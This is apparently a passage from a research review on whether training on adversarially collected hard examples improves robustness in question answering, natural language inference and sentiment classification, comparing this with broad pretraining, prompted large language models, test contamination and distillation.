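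Adding a misleading sentence to the end of each passage reduced the F1 of BiDAF, a network older than BERT, from 75.8 to 34.8. The researchers then retrained it with similar passages added to the training data. Its F1 on the attacked passages rose to 70.4, and its score on ordinary passages barely changed. But when they put the misleading sentence at the start of the passage and drew the fake answers from a new list, the retrained network scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject certain names.

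A developer who had tested only on the first attack would have concluded that the problem was solved. The result is weak evidence about examples written by people, because a program that always adds the same kind of sentence makes it easy for a model to learn a shortcut.

### Weak and strong adversaries

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, had crowdworkers write questions about SQuAD passages and kept only the ones that a model answered wrongly. They ran the collection three times, once each against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Workers succeeded in 59% of attempts against BiDAF, 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa. Each run produced 10,000 training questions. For comparison, the researchers took 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages.

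These are the F1 scores of RoBERTa after training on each set:

| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP | Questions that beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 22.1 |
| Beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 39.9 |
| Beat BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 38.8 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 | 41.0 |

All three hard sets greatly improved the scores in the last two columns, but both of those tests are hard too. DROP, which has many questions about numbers and comparisons, was itself collected with BiDAF in the loop. Natural Questions is more informative because it consists of real Google search queries, collected with no model to beat. Training on questions that beat BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score on Natural Questions about 4 points above its score with ordinary questions, though that score varied by about 3 points between training runs. BERT gained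 1.6 points. The advantage shrank and then reversed when the training questions had to beat stronger models. After training on the questions that beat RoBERTa, BERT scored 5.8 points lower on Natural Questions than after training on ordinary ones.

One explanation is that plain questions rarely beat a strong model, so few of them end up in the training data. Bartolo and colleagues read 100 questions from each collection and found that the passage gave the answer almost word for word in 57% of the SQuAD sample and 42% of the Natural Questions sample, but only 8% of the questions that beat BiDAF. People still ask plain questions, and a model trained only on difficult ones has few plain examples to learn from.

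Errors in the data may also contribute. The researchers called a question answerable if at least one of three other people gave the same answer as its writer. This was true of 88% of the questions that beat BiDAF, 85% of those that beat BERT and 83% of those that beat RoBERTa. The researchers removed unanswerable questions from the tests but did not check every training question, so the training sets collected with stronger models probably contain more wrong answers.

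Some of the apparent weaknesses were specific to a single training run. The questions were collected so that the BERT model in the loop got none of them right. When the researchers retrained BERT on the same data with a different random starting point, it answered 19.7% of them exactly right. Like Kiela and colleagues, they suggested using several models as the adversary.

Training BiDAF on questions it had answered incorrectly did not improve its results on similar questions. Its F1 on a test set of such questions was 15.7 after training on ordinary questions and 11.6 after training on the hard ones. Its score on SQuAD fell by more than 30 points. BERT and RoBERTa did learn from the hard questions collected with the weaker BiDAF, so a hard training set can remain useful for stronger models than the one used to collect it.

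Most of the harm disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the hard questions to all of SQuAD. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD when trained on SQuAD alone, and 86.5 to 86.7 when any of the three hard sets was added. Its score on questions RoBERTa had previously got wrong rose from 26.7 to as much as 45.9. This is encouraging for anyone with a large ordinary dataset, but the researchers didn't report how the mixtures did on Natural Questions or test whether 10,000 extra ordinary questions would have helped as much.

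### Writers with and without a model to fool

The ordinary questions in that study came from the original SQuAD, which other workers had written years earlier. Differences between the two groups of writers could explain part of the results. Kaushik and colleagues removed this problem by randomly assigning workers to three groups. The first tried to fool BERT, the second ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model. All three groups wrote five questions about each passage for the same base pay.

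The experiment took seven months and cost about $50,000. In total, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions about 10,000 passages. From these, the researchers built three training sets for each adversary:

- *Successes:* the questions that fooled the model.
- *Attempts:* questions drawn at random from the same group of writers, whether or not they fooled the model.
- *Ordinary questions:* questions from the writers who had no model.

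Each set had the same number of questions about each passage, 11,330 in all when BERT was the adversary. Comparing unfiltered attempts to fool the model with ordinary questions shows the effect of trying to fool it, and comparing successful attempts with unfiltered ones shows the effect of keeping only the questions that worked.

On the hard tests from Bartolo and colleagues, RoBERTa did clearly better after training on questions that BERT had answered wrongly than after training on ordinary questions. Its exact match score rose from 12.8% to 21.9% on questions that RoBERTa had answered wrongly, from 20.0% to 30.2% on those that BERT had, and from 40.0% to 46.3% on those that BiDAF had. The gains were almost the same, between 6 and 9 points, when the researchers added each training set to 23,100 existing questions. The other two models gained less. BERT's average scores rose by 2 points or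 less on two of these tests and fell by 5 on the third, and its results varied a lot between runs.

The researchers then tested the models on 12 outside datasets, with questions about news, biomedical articles, school textbooks and other material. These are the percentage-point changes in exact match compared with training on ordinary questions, averaged over the 12 datasets from the published scores. BERT was the adversary in each case.

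| Model and training data | Successes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −9.8 | −3.0 |
| RoBERTa | −5.9 | −1.3 |
| ELECTRA | −6.4 | −1.4 |
| BERT, with 23,100 existing questions added | −6.1 | −1.8 |
| RoBERTa, with 23,100 existing questions added | −5.5 | −0.7 |

The table omits ELECTRA with the existing questions because its published success figures repeat BERT's on 10 of the 12 datasets, apparently by mistake.

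Training on ordinary questions gave better results than training on successes on all 12 datasets for BERT, and on 11 each for RoBERTa and ELECTRA. BERT's average probably makes training on successes look worse than it is. BERT's scores after that training typically had a standard deviation of 3 to 8 points over ten runs, compared with about 1 point for ordinary questions, so some of the runs must have gone badly. RoBERTa's results varied much less, so its 5.9-point loss is more reliable.

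The exception for RoBERTa and ELECTRA was DROP, where training on successes raised RoBERTa's exact match by 9.7 points and training on attempts raised it by 13.7. People trying to fool BERT asked more questions that needed numerical reasoning (18 of 100 sampled attempts, versus 7 of 100 ordinary questions), and DROP has many such questions. Hard examples therefore helped with a real weakness, on a dataset from another source. But because DROP's creators also used a model in the loop, it is closer to the hard tests than to the other 11 datasets. Excluding DROP, RoBERTa would lose an average of 7.3 points with successes and 2.6 with attempts.

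Hard examples sometimes lowered results even when mixed with ordinary ones. When the successes were added to the 23,100 existing questions, RoBERTa did worse on ten of the 12 datasets than when trained on the existing questions alone, and its average over all 12 fell by 4.4 points. Adding ordinary questions instead raised the average by 1.1 points.

### Why the failed attempts were useful

Training on attempts to fool the model, many of which failed, gave better results on nearly every outside dataset than training only on successful attempts. The two training sets gave about equal results on the hard tests. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

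Wrong reference answers could be part of the reason. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and a question with a wrong reference answer will usually count as fooling the model. About 13,600 of the roughly 50,000 questions written against BERT are in the success sets. If 5% of the 50,000 had wrong reference answers and nearly all of those counted as successes, they would make up about 18% of the successes. One published example of a success is "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which combines two questions, although the answer has to be a single stretch of text.

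Keeping only the successes also narrows the subject matter. The random attempts included about twice as many "when" questions as the successes (103 compared with 50, in sets of 1,130). Discarding the failed attempts removes many of the questions that the current model can answer, but a new model that starts from pretrained weights still has to learn to answer them.

The size of the loss also depended on the adversary. When writers tried to fool ELECTRA, RoBERTa lost only 2.3 points from training on successes and 0.6 from training on attempts. ELECTRA was slightly stronger than BERT on the original task, so this result doesn't fit a simple rule that stronger adversaries yield worse training data. But the two differed by less than one point, much less than BiDAF and BERT did.

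### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Both of these experiments collected hard examples once, against a fixed model. Supporters of the method can object that a fair trial needs repeated rounds of collection and retraining, because each round concentrates on a few weaknesses, but many rounds together might cover most of what the task requires. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* makes this argument for natural language inference and tests it over 20 rounds.

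The researchers used only ten passages to make such a long series affordable. One group of workers wrote examples with no model, one tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round. Each group wrote 550 examples a round, or about 11,000 in total.

Training on ordinary examples gave the best results for the first four rounds, but by the end, training on examples written against the updated model gave better results. The model trained on those examples made 26% fewer errors on a test written by experts than the model trained on ordinary examples. If the model trained on ordinary examples had an accuracy of 80%, for instance, 26% fewer errors would mean an accuracy of 85.2%.

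The examples written against the updated model were also more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure, and contained fewer of the accidental patterns that let a model guess the label. This supports the argument that when the model keeps improving, people have to keep finding new kinds of examples that it gets wrong.

The paper provides good evidence that many rounds can produce better training data for a task, but no clear evidence that the benefit extends to text from other sources. The researchers tried two existing tests: HANS, which has sentence pairs that share many words but often don't follow from each other, and the part of the MNLI dataset from genres that are missing from its training data. The paper describes the accuracies on both as comparable and gives no figures.

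### Reconciling the results

The findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because researchers compared hard examples with different baselines. In the randomised experiment, adding hard questions to BERT's 23,100 existing questions raised its average exact match on the outside datasets by 9 points, while adding the same number of ordinary questions raised it by 15. Most of BERT's gain therefore came from having more questions, and hard questions helped less than ordinary ones. A team that tested only the hard questions would have concluded that they improve results on other data.

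The number of examples per passage may explain these results better than the number of rounds does. People wrote about 1,100 examples per passage in the 20-round experiment, while the training set in the randomised experiment averaged 3.3 questions per passage. Someone writing the thousandth ordinary example about a passage will probably repeat what others have written, but having to fool an updated model prevents this. At 3.3 questions per passage, ordinary writers won't run out of ideas, and each new passage adds new vocabulary and facts. Hard examples may therefore be most valuable when ordinary writers have stopped producing anything new. This remains a guess, because no experiment here varied the number of rounds while keeping the number of examples per passage fixed.

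The proportion of hard questions in the training data also differed. The hard questions that Bartolo and colleagues added to SQuAD made up about a tenth of the data, and accuracy on SQuAD did not fall. In the randomised experiment, hard questions made up about a third. But the tests differed too. Adding hard questions in the randomised experiment lowered RoBERTa's scores on outside datasets but hardly changed its score on the existing kind of question (from 73.5% to 72.6%). A stable score on questions from the original source is therefore not enough to show that a mixture is safe.

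Whether training on hard examples helps probably depends most on the choice of test. A test that experts write to cover many phenomena has a far higher share of rare and difficult cases than ordinary text, so a model can improve on the test while getting worse on ordinary text.

With the existing questions included, training on successes raised RoBERTa's exact match by an average of 8.2 points on the three hard tests and lowered it by 6.3 points on the 11 outside datasets other than DROP. As a rough estimate, if the questions in use are a mixture of these two kinds, successes are the better choice only when the hard kind makes up more than 6.3/(6.3 + 8.2), or about 43%. For attempts, the gain was 8.3 points and the loss 1.3, so the threshold is about 14%.

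These shares depend on treating the 11 datasets as typical of ordinary questions, which they may not be. The difference between the shares is more reliable, since both come from the same writers, passages and tests. Keeping the failed attempts preserved nearly all of the benefit on hard questions and removed most of the loss on ordinary ones.

### What carries over to sentiment

Bartolo and colleagues saw "no reason in principle" why other tasks would give different results. They expected the method to help most on mature datasets where models already outperform people, and to add little where ordinary examples are still challenging. Two-label sentiment classification of film and product reviews is a mature task in this sense. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* names sentiment analysis as a subject for future work.

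In question answering, the correct answer to a question about a passage depends fairly little on who collected the data, but in sentiment classification the meaning of "neutral" varies between datasets. New training sentences could therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the target data define "neutral" the same way.

The most favourable controlled evidence on sentiment comes from the film reviews edited for Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's study. Training on them improved accuracy on data from other sources in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, the editors were not trying to fool a model, so the result doesn't establish whether training on sentences written to fool a classifier also helps.

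Offensive-language detection is closer to sentiment classification than question answering is, since the model also assigns a label to a whole text. Kaushik and colleagues report that Dinan and colleagues (2019) found classifiers trained on several rounds of hard examples to be harder for people to fool than classifiers trained on ordinary data. That gain matters for a system that users attack on purpose, but it was measured on a hard test and may not carry over to other data. In question answering, RoBERTa made similar gains while its scores on other data fell.

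For training on perturbed word vectors, there is a direct test on sentiment from other sources. Yuan and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning on Amazon reviews with five methods meant to make models more robust, including FreeLB. In the first version of their paper, these were the differences in accuracy between FreeLB and plain fine-tuning:

| Test data | Change with FreeLB (points) | Test texts |
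|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | +0.6 | 4,320 |
| SemEval | −2.0 | 20,622 |
| SST | +1.5 | 1,067 |

The average change is almost zero. With so few test sentences, a single accuracy score has a standard error of about 0.8 points on DynaSent and 1.3 on SST, so the two gains could easily be due to chance. The loss on SemEval is too large to be explained by the sample of tweets, though another training run might have given a different result. That version of the paper also gives inconsistent figures for the size of the network, which makes its absolute scores harder to compare with other results. Across the five tasks in their benchmark, Yuan and colleagues concluded that none of the methods offered a significant improvement over plain fine-tuning, though some helped slightly in particular cases.

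The FreeLB result is weak evidence about performance on sentences like those in DynaSent, because perturbing a vector adds no new language or labels. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews that include no plain statements labelled neutral will not learn about such statements from small changes to those reviews.

DynaSent's design follows some of the lessons from question answering. Potts and colleagues kept unsuccessful attempts to fool the model, had five people label every sentence and mixed the new data with older reviews. They also gave workers real sentences to edit, which Kaushik and colleagues recommend to stop writers from drifting towards whatever fools the model fastest. However, DynaSent used a strong model in the loop and had only two rounds, while hard examples took four rounds to catch up in the 20-round experiment.

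Potts and colleagues changed too many other things when retraining to isolate the effect of the hard sentences, but a version of the randomised experiment could do so. It would need an equal number of ordinary Yelp sentences for comparison, labelled by the same workers under the same instructions. Without that comparison, a classifier that improved on SemEval tweets after training on DynaSent might only have learned that plain statements count as neutral, which it could have learned just as well from ordinary sentences.

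## Large language models: robustness from broad pretraining

Training on hard examples is one way to prepare a classifier for text from new sources. Another is to pretrain the model on a huge and varied body of text before teaching it to classify sentiment. Such text contains negation, irony and plain statements of fact in many styles, so the model may learn to handle them without anyone looking for its failures. Developers can combine the two approaches, but if broad pretraining gives most of the benefit, hard training examples may not be worth collecting.

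### Early evidence from pretrained encoders

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared encoders such as BERT with older kinds of classifier on seven datasets, four of them for sentiment. In one experiment, they trained on SST and tested on IMDb, then did the reverse. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Classifier | Train SST, test SST | Train SST, test IMDb | Train IMDb, test IMDb | Train IMDb, test SST |
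|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| LSTM | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| CNN | 85.3 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| BERT, base size | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| BERT, large size | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa, large size | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

The CNN was almost as accurate as the smaller BERT on IMDb, but BERT was 4.6 points more accurate when both were tested on SST instead. A developer who had tested only on IMDb would have missed most of BERT's advantage.

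A larger network did not help by itself, since the large BERT lost at least as much as the small one. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text than BERT, lost the least. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the variety of the pretraining text was part of the reason. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because some of the older classifiers used word vectors trained on about 840 billion words and word fragments, compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT.

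The advantage was less clear for milder shifts. When the researchers trained on reviews of American restaurants and tested on reviews of Chinese, Italian and Japanese ones, RoBERTa lost an average of 1 point, while an LSTM gained about half a point. RoBERTa was still more accurate than the LSTM on all three cuisines. Pretraining had raised its accuracy everywhere, but the shift caused little loss for pretraining to prevent. On Amazon reviews, BERT handled a shift from men's to women's clothing well but a shift from baby clothing to music badly.

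### A prompted model against a fine-tuned one

The encoders in these experiments still learned the task from one collection of reviews. A prompted language model doesn't have to, which removes one source of shortcuts. Yuan and colleagues ran several such models on the sentiment tests in BOSS, where T5-large had done badly after training on Amazon reviews. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST |
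|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 75.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, no examples | 75.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 46.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, no examples | 85.6 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 77.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Amazon examples in the prompt | 87.8 | 77.2 | 65.3 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, examples from the tested dataset | – | 79.1 | 66.8 | 75.0 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, beat T5-large by 27 points on DynaSent, even though it was given no labelled examples. It trailed by 5 points on Amazon, where T5-large had been trained on 30,000 reviews. Yuan and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning a small model is better when there is plenty of training data from the right source, and prompting a large one is better otherwise.

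The 27-point lead probably overstates how much better GPT-3.5-turbo understood the sentences. Its lead was 18 points on SemEval and only 2 on SST, so it gained most where "neutral" covers plain statements of fact. Much of the benefit of prompting may therefore have come from avoiding the definition of "neutral" that T5-large had learned from three-star Amazon reviews.

Broad pretraining alone was also not enough. Meta's LLaMA-7B, a smaller model without instruction tuning, did worse than T5-large on SemEval and SST.

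### GPT-4o on DynaSent

*ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (Beno, 2025) compares broad training and hard examples more directly. Beno tested two sizes of the ELECTRA encoder and two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The fine-tuned versions learned from 102,097 training sentences from SST and both rounds of DynaSent. The versions without fine-tuning received only an instruction to label a review negative, neutral or positive. The table gives macro F1, averaged over two runs, alongside Potts and colleagues' estimates of human performance.

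| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | SST, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA Base, fine-tuned | 82.1 | 70.7 | 69.0 |
| ELECTRA Large, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 77.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction only | 81.2 | 77.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o, instruction only | 81.0 | 80.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 89.7 | 87.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 89.0 | 74.0 |
| Human estimate | 88 | 90 | – |

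Given only an instruction, GPT-4o did better on both hard sets than on ordinary film-review sentences. The sentences in the hard sets had been difficult for particular RoBERTa classifiers, and most of that difficulty did not carry over to GPT-4o, a much larger model.

GPT-4o's lower score on SST is mostly due to the metric and the neutral label. In the first run, its accuracy was nearly the same on all three test sets, at 80.9% on Round 1, 80.6% on Round 2 and 80.5% on SST. Only 389 of the 2,210 SST test sentences are neutral, but the neutral class makes up a third of the macro F1. With an accuracy of 80.5% and a macro F1 of 72, GPT-4o's F1 on neutral must have been around 40. People who relabeled SST's development set for Potts and colleagues confirmed only 19% of its neutral labels, so many of GPT-4o's errors involving the neutral label may be reasonable readings.

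ELECTRA Large was trained on about 13,000 Round 2 sentences, many of which workers had written to fool a classifier. GPT-4o still beat it on that round without training on any of them. On Round 1, which supplied 79% of the training sentences, ELECTRA Large was 5 points ahead. Broad training thus made up for a modest number of hard examples from the same source, but not for a large number. GPT-4o is also far larger than ELECTRA Large, so the result can't separate the effect of varied text from the effect of model size.

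Beno also gave GPT-4o-mini a fine-tuned ELECTRA model's prediction along with each sentence. Adding ELECTRA Base's predictions raised GPT-4o-mini's score on Round 1 from 81.2 to 86.4 but lowered it on Round 2 from 77.0 to 75.3. ELECTRA Base was weaker than GPT-4o-mini on Round 2, and its wrong predictions apparently caused more errors than its correct ones fixed.

### What fine-tuning on hard sentences added

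Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 8.5 points on Round 1 and by 10 on Round 2. The fine-tuning cost about $33 in computing fees, not counting the roughly $20,000 that Potts and colleagues had spent to have people label the DynaSent sentences. Both fine-tuned GPT models scored above the human estimate on Round 1. On Round 2, GPT-4o scored within a point of the human estimate, a difference too small to detect with 720 test sentences, and GPT-4o-mini scored 3 points below it.

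A model that scores above the estimate doesn't necessarily read the sentences better than a careful person, because the fine-tuned models had tens of thousands of examples from which to learn how most crowdworkers would label a sentence.

GPT-4o-mini also gained nearly 6 points on SST, but the training mixture included all 8,544 SST training sentences, which made up 8% of it. The gain is therefore not evidence that training on hard sentences about restaurants helps with film reviews. SST was a same-source test, as were both rounds of DynaSent. Repeating the fine-tuning without the SST sentences would show how much of the gain came from DynaSent, and a test on tweets would be better still.

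### Neutral text and sarcasm

Newer results show that large models have almost exhausted the two-label tests but still have trouble with other kinds of sentiment. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Distillation for Sentiment Analysis*, assembled twelve existing tests into a benchmark called SentiBench. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive and Efficient Distillation for Lightweight Sentiment Analysis Models*, used it to test several models, with these F1 scores among the results:

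| Model | SST, two labels | Tweets, three labels | Irony, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1 | 70.8 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 97.1 | 68.8 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 96.8 | 68.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 94.9 | 62.8 | 83.1 |

The tweets are ordinary ones from SemEval. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small T5 model on 3,000 of them, and it scored 66.0, only a few points below the best large model. Since models so different in size and training score so similarly, disputed labels are probably limiting all of their scores.

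*Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* reports that the GPT model, with a basic prompt, had an accuracy of 62% on SB10k, a set of German tweets, compared with 91% on two-label SST. The GPT model correctly classified only 52% of the neutral tweets, and the Gemini model 37%. Of the tweets the GPT model classified as negative, 59% had a different label.

Adding a few examples to the prompt raised the GPT model's accuracy on SB10k by 10 points and on SST by only 2. The examples may have helped mainly by showing how the annotators separated neutral from the other labels. If so, the model's errors came at least partly from not knowing that convention, and a user could fix some of them by defining the labels more clearly.

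Models differ much more on sarcasm. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) used 1,000 social-media posts about academic research, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from a prompt designed to produce difficult examples. The test's five categories are praise, critique, sarcasm, questions and procedural remarks. GPT-5 Mini recognised 99% of the hard sarcastic posts, GPT-4o-mini 26%, GPT-5 Nano 5%, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters 4%.

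GPT-4o-mini had scored 77 on DynaSent's second round without training, so a respectable score on one hard test did not predict this failure. But missing sarcasm isn't always a sentiment error. A model that labels a sarcastic post as critique has misjudged the tone but correctly identified the writer's disapproval. Only sarcastic posts mistaken for praise would count as sentiment errors.

The 99% figure should also be read with some caution, because Haman kept a post only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, and then checked the labels himself. This removed posts on which strong models disagree, much as DynaSent's tests leave out sentences on which people disagree. GPT-5 Mini also belongs to the same family as one of the models that wrote and judged the posts, so it may share that model's habits. Haman acknowledged that the results apply to clear cases.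 He also cited earlier work in which both people and models were unreliable at detecting sarcasm, which suggests that sarcasm in real posts is often less clear.

These scores largely don't measure how well models handle mixed sentiment. The DynaSent test sets contain no sentences that most annotators labeled mixed, and Beno instructed the models not to answer "mixed". A model can therefore score 90 and still handle a sentence like "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses" badly.

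Results in other languages are uneven too. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), GPT-4 without examples classified sentiment better, on average across several languages, than a simple classifier trained on all the available data, but all the models did poorly on French. The survey *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* cites a study of 12 languages in which GPT models matched or beat the best earlier fine-tuned models.

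### Whether the models had seen the tests

A language model's pretraining data may include a test set and its labels. Yuan and colleagues raised this problem about their own results, noting that nobody outside the companies that train these models can be sure which datasets were absent from pretraining. They added that the only certain shift is one in time, which requires data released after a model's training ended.

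A simple calculation shows how much such contamination could matter. Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the test texts and gets the others right at a rate *a*. Its accuracy is then

*m* + (1 − *m*)*a*.

If GPT-4o had memorised 10% of DynaSent and scored 81%, its accuracy on the rest would be about 79%, so memorisation would have raised its score by only about two points. Memorisation could explain GPT-3.5-turbo's whole lead over T5-large only if the model had memorised 52% of the DynaSent test set. That seems unlikely, because GPT-3.5-turbo got only 77% of the SST sentences right even though their labels have been on the web since 2013.

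Contamination is a greater concern for ordinary review tests, whose labels come from the star ratings posted with the reviews. A model trained on an IMDb review together with its rating could have learned the label without seeing the dataset. Seeing the original reviews' star ratings would help less on DynaSent's Round 1 test, because they don't predict its labels. Model scores of 94 to 98 on IMDb and Yelp may therefore be more inflated than scores of about 80 on DynaSent.

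Newly written tests such as Haman's avoid the problem only until later models train on them. Using language models to generate the texts also creates a risk that the generating model and the model under test share tendencies.

### Whether small models keep the robustness of large ones

Running a large model on millions of reviews is expensive, so developers often use distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the answers of a large "teacher". The student is trained only on texts the developer chooses. It could gain the teacher's robustness, or it could match the teacher only on similar texts.

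Hendrycks and colleagues found signs that DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, is less robust than the original. Its score fell by 10.2 points from questions about CNN articles to questions about Daily Mail articles, while BERT's fell by 6.6. But they saw no such loss in sentiment classification. After training on reviews of American restaurants, DistilBERT was as accurate as BERT, or slightly more accurate, on reviews of the other three cuisines.

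Distillation from large language models has worked well on SentiBench. Zhang and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to teach one with 1.2 billion. The teacher analysed and rewrote reviews and tweets, explaining its reasoning, and the student trained on its output. They removed texts that overlapped with the tests. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | SST, two labels | Tweets, three labels | Irony |
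|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 88.9 | 58.8 | 35.8 |
| Student after distillation | 94.5 | 68.4 | 73.8 |
| Teacher | 97.1 | 68.8 | 84.0 |

The student was not trained on irony detection, so this skill carried over from other training. But the gain of 38 points exaggerates how much it learned about irony. A program that always gives the same answer has a macro F1 of 33 when two labels are equally common, so the untrained student may hardly have been performing the task. Zhang and colleagues also found that students trained only on sentiment and emotion labels did poorly on irony. Results improved when they varied the prompts and added about 100 unrelated language tasks, which again supports broad training.

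With more varied instructions, Xie and colleagues raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama student to 82.9 on irony, about one point below its teacher. The student remained far behind on harder tasks, such as identifying who holds an opinion about what, where it scored 36.0 compared with the teacher's 50.1. These tests don't measure transfer to new sources very well, because the distillation texts came from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Twitter, which also supplied several of the tests.

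A stricter test is to distil on one source and test on others. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, trained students on SST and tested them on Yelp and on customer reviews of products. After ordinary distillation, a small DeBERTa encoder scored 92.7% on SST, 91.4% on Yelp and 87.3% on the product reviews. A larger student from the Qwen family scored 93.5%, 84.7% and 74.6%, so the student with the higher SST score did worse on both other sources. The Qwen student's score on product reviews also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, so a developer who trained it only once could have ended up with a much better or much worse model.

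It is unclear how much robustness these students lost, because the comparison doesn't include the teachers' own scores. The teachers were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they may not have been very robust themselves.

### Hard examples after broad training

Two of the distillation experiments also test what kind of example a broadly trained model learns most from. Xie and colleagues started with 100,000 pairs of instructions and texts and kept half of them. They measured difficulty by how low the student ranked the teacher's answer among the answers it considered likely. They then sorted the *M* examples for each instruction from easiest to hardest, and kept the example at rank ρ with probability

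(ρ − 0.5)/*M*.

About three quarters of the examples kept by this procedure come from the harder half, and the rest come from the easier half. The student trained on them averaged 69.9 over the twelve tests, close to the 70.2 it reached with all 100,000 examples. When the researchers kept only the hardest half, the score was 69.2. They thought that training only on difficult examples hindered learning, which agrees with the finding in question answering that failed attempts to fool a model are worth keeping. The teacher's wrong answers may also have lowered the score, since the researchers didn't check its output and examples with wrong answers will often look difficult to the student.

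Kannangara and Dutta did nearly the opposite, giving less weight in training to texts on which the teacher's predictions were unstable, which probably included many hard ones. To measure stability, they had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each training text in several styles without changing its label, and checked how much the teacher's predictions varied between versions. For sentiment, the method changed the DeBERTa student's scores on the two outside sources by less than half a point. The Qwen student gained 3.2 points on customer reviews, lost 1.1 on Yelp and lost 3.4 on SST. The method helped much more in question answering, where shortcuts had done more damage.

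Favouring hard examples therefore seems to reduce the amount of training data needed, but there is little sign in either experiment that it makes a sentiment classifier more robust. The results for prompting are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo gained 4.6 points on DynaSent when prompted with examples from DynaSent, but it also gained 2.7 points when prompted with ordinary Amazon reviews. On SemEval and SST, examples of either kind made it slightly worse.

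Fine-tuning on DynaSent had a larger effect, cutting GPT-4o's errors on Round 1 roughly in half. The model may have become better at interpreting sentences, or it may have come to match how DynaSent's annotators used the neutral label. The second explanation becomes more likely as models improve, because a model that already handles negation and irony well gains less from examples of them but still needs examples to predict how a particular team of annotators used a label.

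Hard tests have kept more of their value than hard training data, as long as someone renews them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini now score about the same on DynaSent's first round, but GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano differ by 94 points on the sarcastic posts from 2026. That difference matters more than any score on ordinary reviews to a company choosing the cheapest model that can read its customers' comments.
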